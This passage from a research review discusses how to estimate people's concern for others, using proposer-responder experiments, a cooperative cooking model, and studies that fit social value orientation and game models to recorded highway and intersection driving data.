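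Beliefs remain a problem whenever the partner can respond. A proposer may offer more to one responder than to another out of concern, or because they expect different replies. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can tell the proposer how each partner responds. Suppose a proposer with 10 dollars can offer 5 or 2. One partner accepts either offer, while the other always accepts 5 but accepts 2 only half the time. For a linear altruist, the log odds of offering 5 are η(3λ − 3) with the first partner and η(1 + 4λ) with the second. A proposer who offers 5 to the first partner 18 percent of the time and to the second 95 percent of the time has a λ of 0.5 and an η of 1. This method works only if the proposer believes the experimenter and doesn't resent the partner who rejects low offers.

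Reputation is harder to handle. Policies in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model depend only on the current situation. If the description of that situation leaves out how the players treated each other earlier, a selfish cook who passes tomatoes to get help later may look altruistic. Including this history would solve the problem but multiply the number of situations. The kitchen, with 3,420 situations, was already the largest that fit in the researchers' graphics memory.

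### Inferring concern from human driving

Road traffic provides plenty of data on people responding to each other from moment to moment, but researchers don't know the drivers' own rewards, and drivers usually know little about each other. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a driver can't normally observe where someone else is trying to go, so the driver's concern can apply only to what they can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort.

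Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate concern for others from recorded traffic on American and German highways. They describe it by an angle, called social value orientation, which sets the weights on two rewards:

R = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × others' reward

For angles below 90 degrees, λ is the tangent of the angle, so 45 degrees corresponds to a λ of 1. The method updates its estimate of each driver's angle as the car moves and uses that estimate to predict the car's path over the next five seconds. In the American data, the average error was 0.28 meters, compared with 0.35 meters for the best existing method tested.

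The angle can improve predictions without measuring concern for others. In one example, a car merged in front of a slower one. The slower driver's estimated angle rose from about 0 to about 135 degrees, which the researchers interpret as strong altruism, then fell to about 22 degrees after the merge. These changes took only seconds, although the model assumes the angle stays constant during a short interaction. At 135 degrees, the weight on the driver's own reward is negative, so the driver would prefer to be worse off. The slower car was already moving at about 7 meters per second before the merge, so traffic ahead may have held it back. The estimate could reflect the driver's circumstances more than concern for the other driver.

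In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) compare selfish and cooperative explanations by fitting three versions of a model to the paths of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. In the first, drivers pursue their own goals and anticipate each other's responses. In the second, they react to fixed predictions of what others will do. In the third, they minimize everyone's total cost, which for two drivers means each has a λ of 1.

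All three fit the recorded paths almost equally well, with average errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 meters. The researchers then predicted vehicles they had not used for fitting, knowing each one's starting position and route but not where it would end up:

| Version | Average error | With another vehicle to respond to | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, anticipating others | 7.45 m | 7.62 m | 7.16 m |
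| Self-interested, fixed predictions | 7.78 m | 8.09 m | 7.23 m |
| Cooperative | 7.77 m | 8.04 m | 7.31 m |

The first version did better mainly when there was another vehicle to respond to, as expected if drivers anticipate each other. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers are best described as pursuing their own objectives. But the advantage is only about 0.3 meters. In a smaller test where the models also knew the end point, the cooperative version had a slightly lower error than the first (4.09 against 4.33 meters), though the difference was not significant. The comparison also covers only λ values of 0 and 1, so an intermediate value such as 0.2 might fit the drivers better than either.

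In this model, self-interest includes avoiding other cars, though a driver might do this for their own safety or for the other driver's. The data also provide little evidence of how much weight drivers put on avoiding conflicts, whatever their reason. For 71 percent of the tested drivers who faced crossing traffic, changing that weight barely affected the model's fit, because the recorded cars rarely came close enough for it to matter.

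Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) handle drivers' beliefs differently in *Pride and Prejudice*. In their model of lane changes, drivers are unsure of each other's preferences and communicate them through small movements. The model's reward includes a penalty for making surrounding cars slow down, which could represent courtesy or fear of a rear-end collision. When drivers had to change lanes, the model reduced prediction errors by up to 20 percent compared with a version without this communication. People who drove in an experiment also completed questionnaires, and their scores were positively correlated with the model's measures of communication. This provides some evidence beyond predicted paths, but it concerns communication, not altruism.

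*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) avoids modeling beliefs by using the path that the partner actually took over the next three seconds. This keeps errors in a model of the partner out of the estimated preferences, but it treats drivers as if they foresaw their partner's movements perfectly. To test whether the estimated preferences apply to other people, the researchers predict the choices of each of the ten pairs of drivers from the data on the other nine.

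A driving simulator could test concern more directly. The experimenter could pay drivers for arriving early, so that the cost of giving way is known, and vary how much a real second person loses if the driver doesn't give way. A computer could steer the second person's car along the same path every time, so that the driver has no behavior to predict or influence. A driver who cares only about their own money and safety would give way equally often regardless of the second person's loss, while an altruistic driver would give way more often when the loss is larger.
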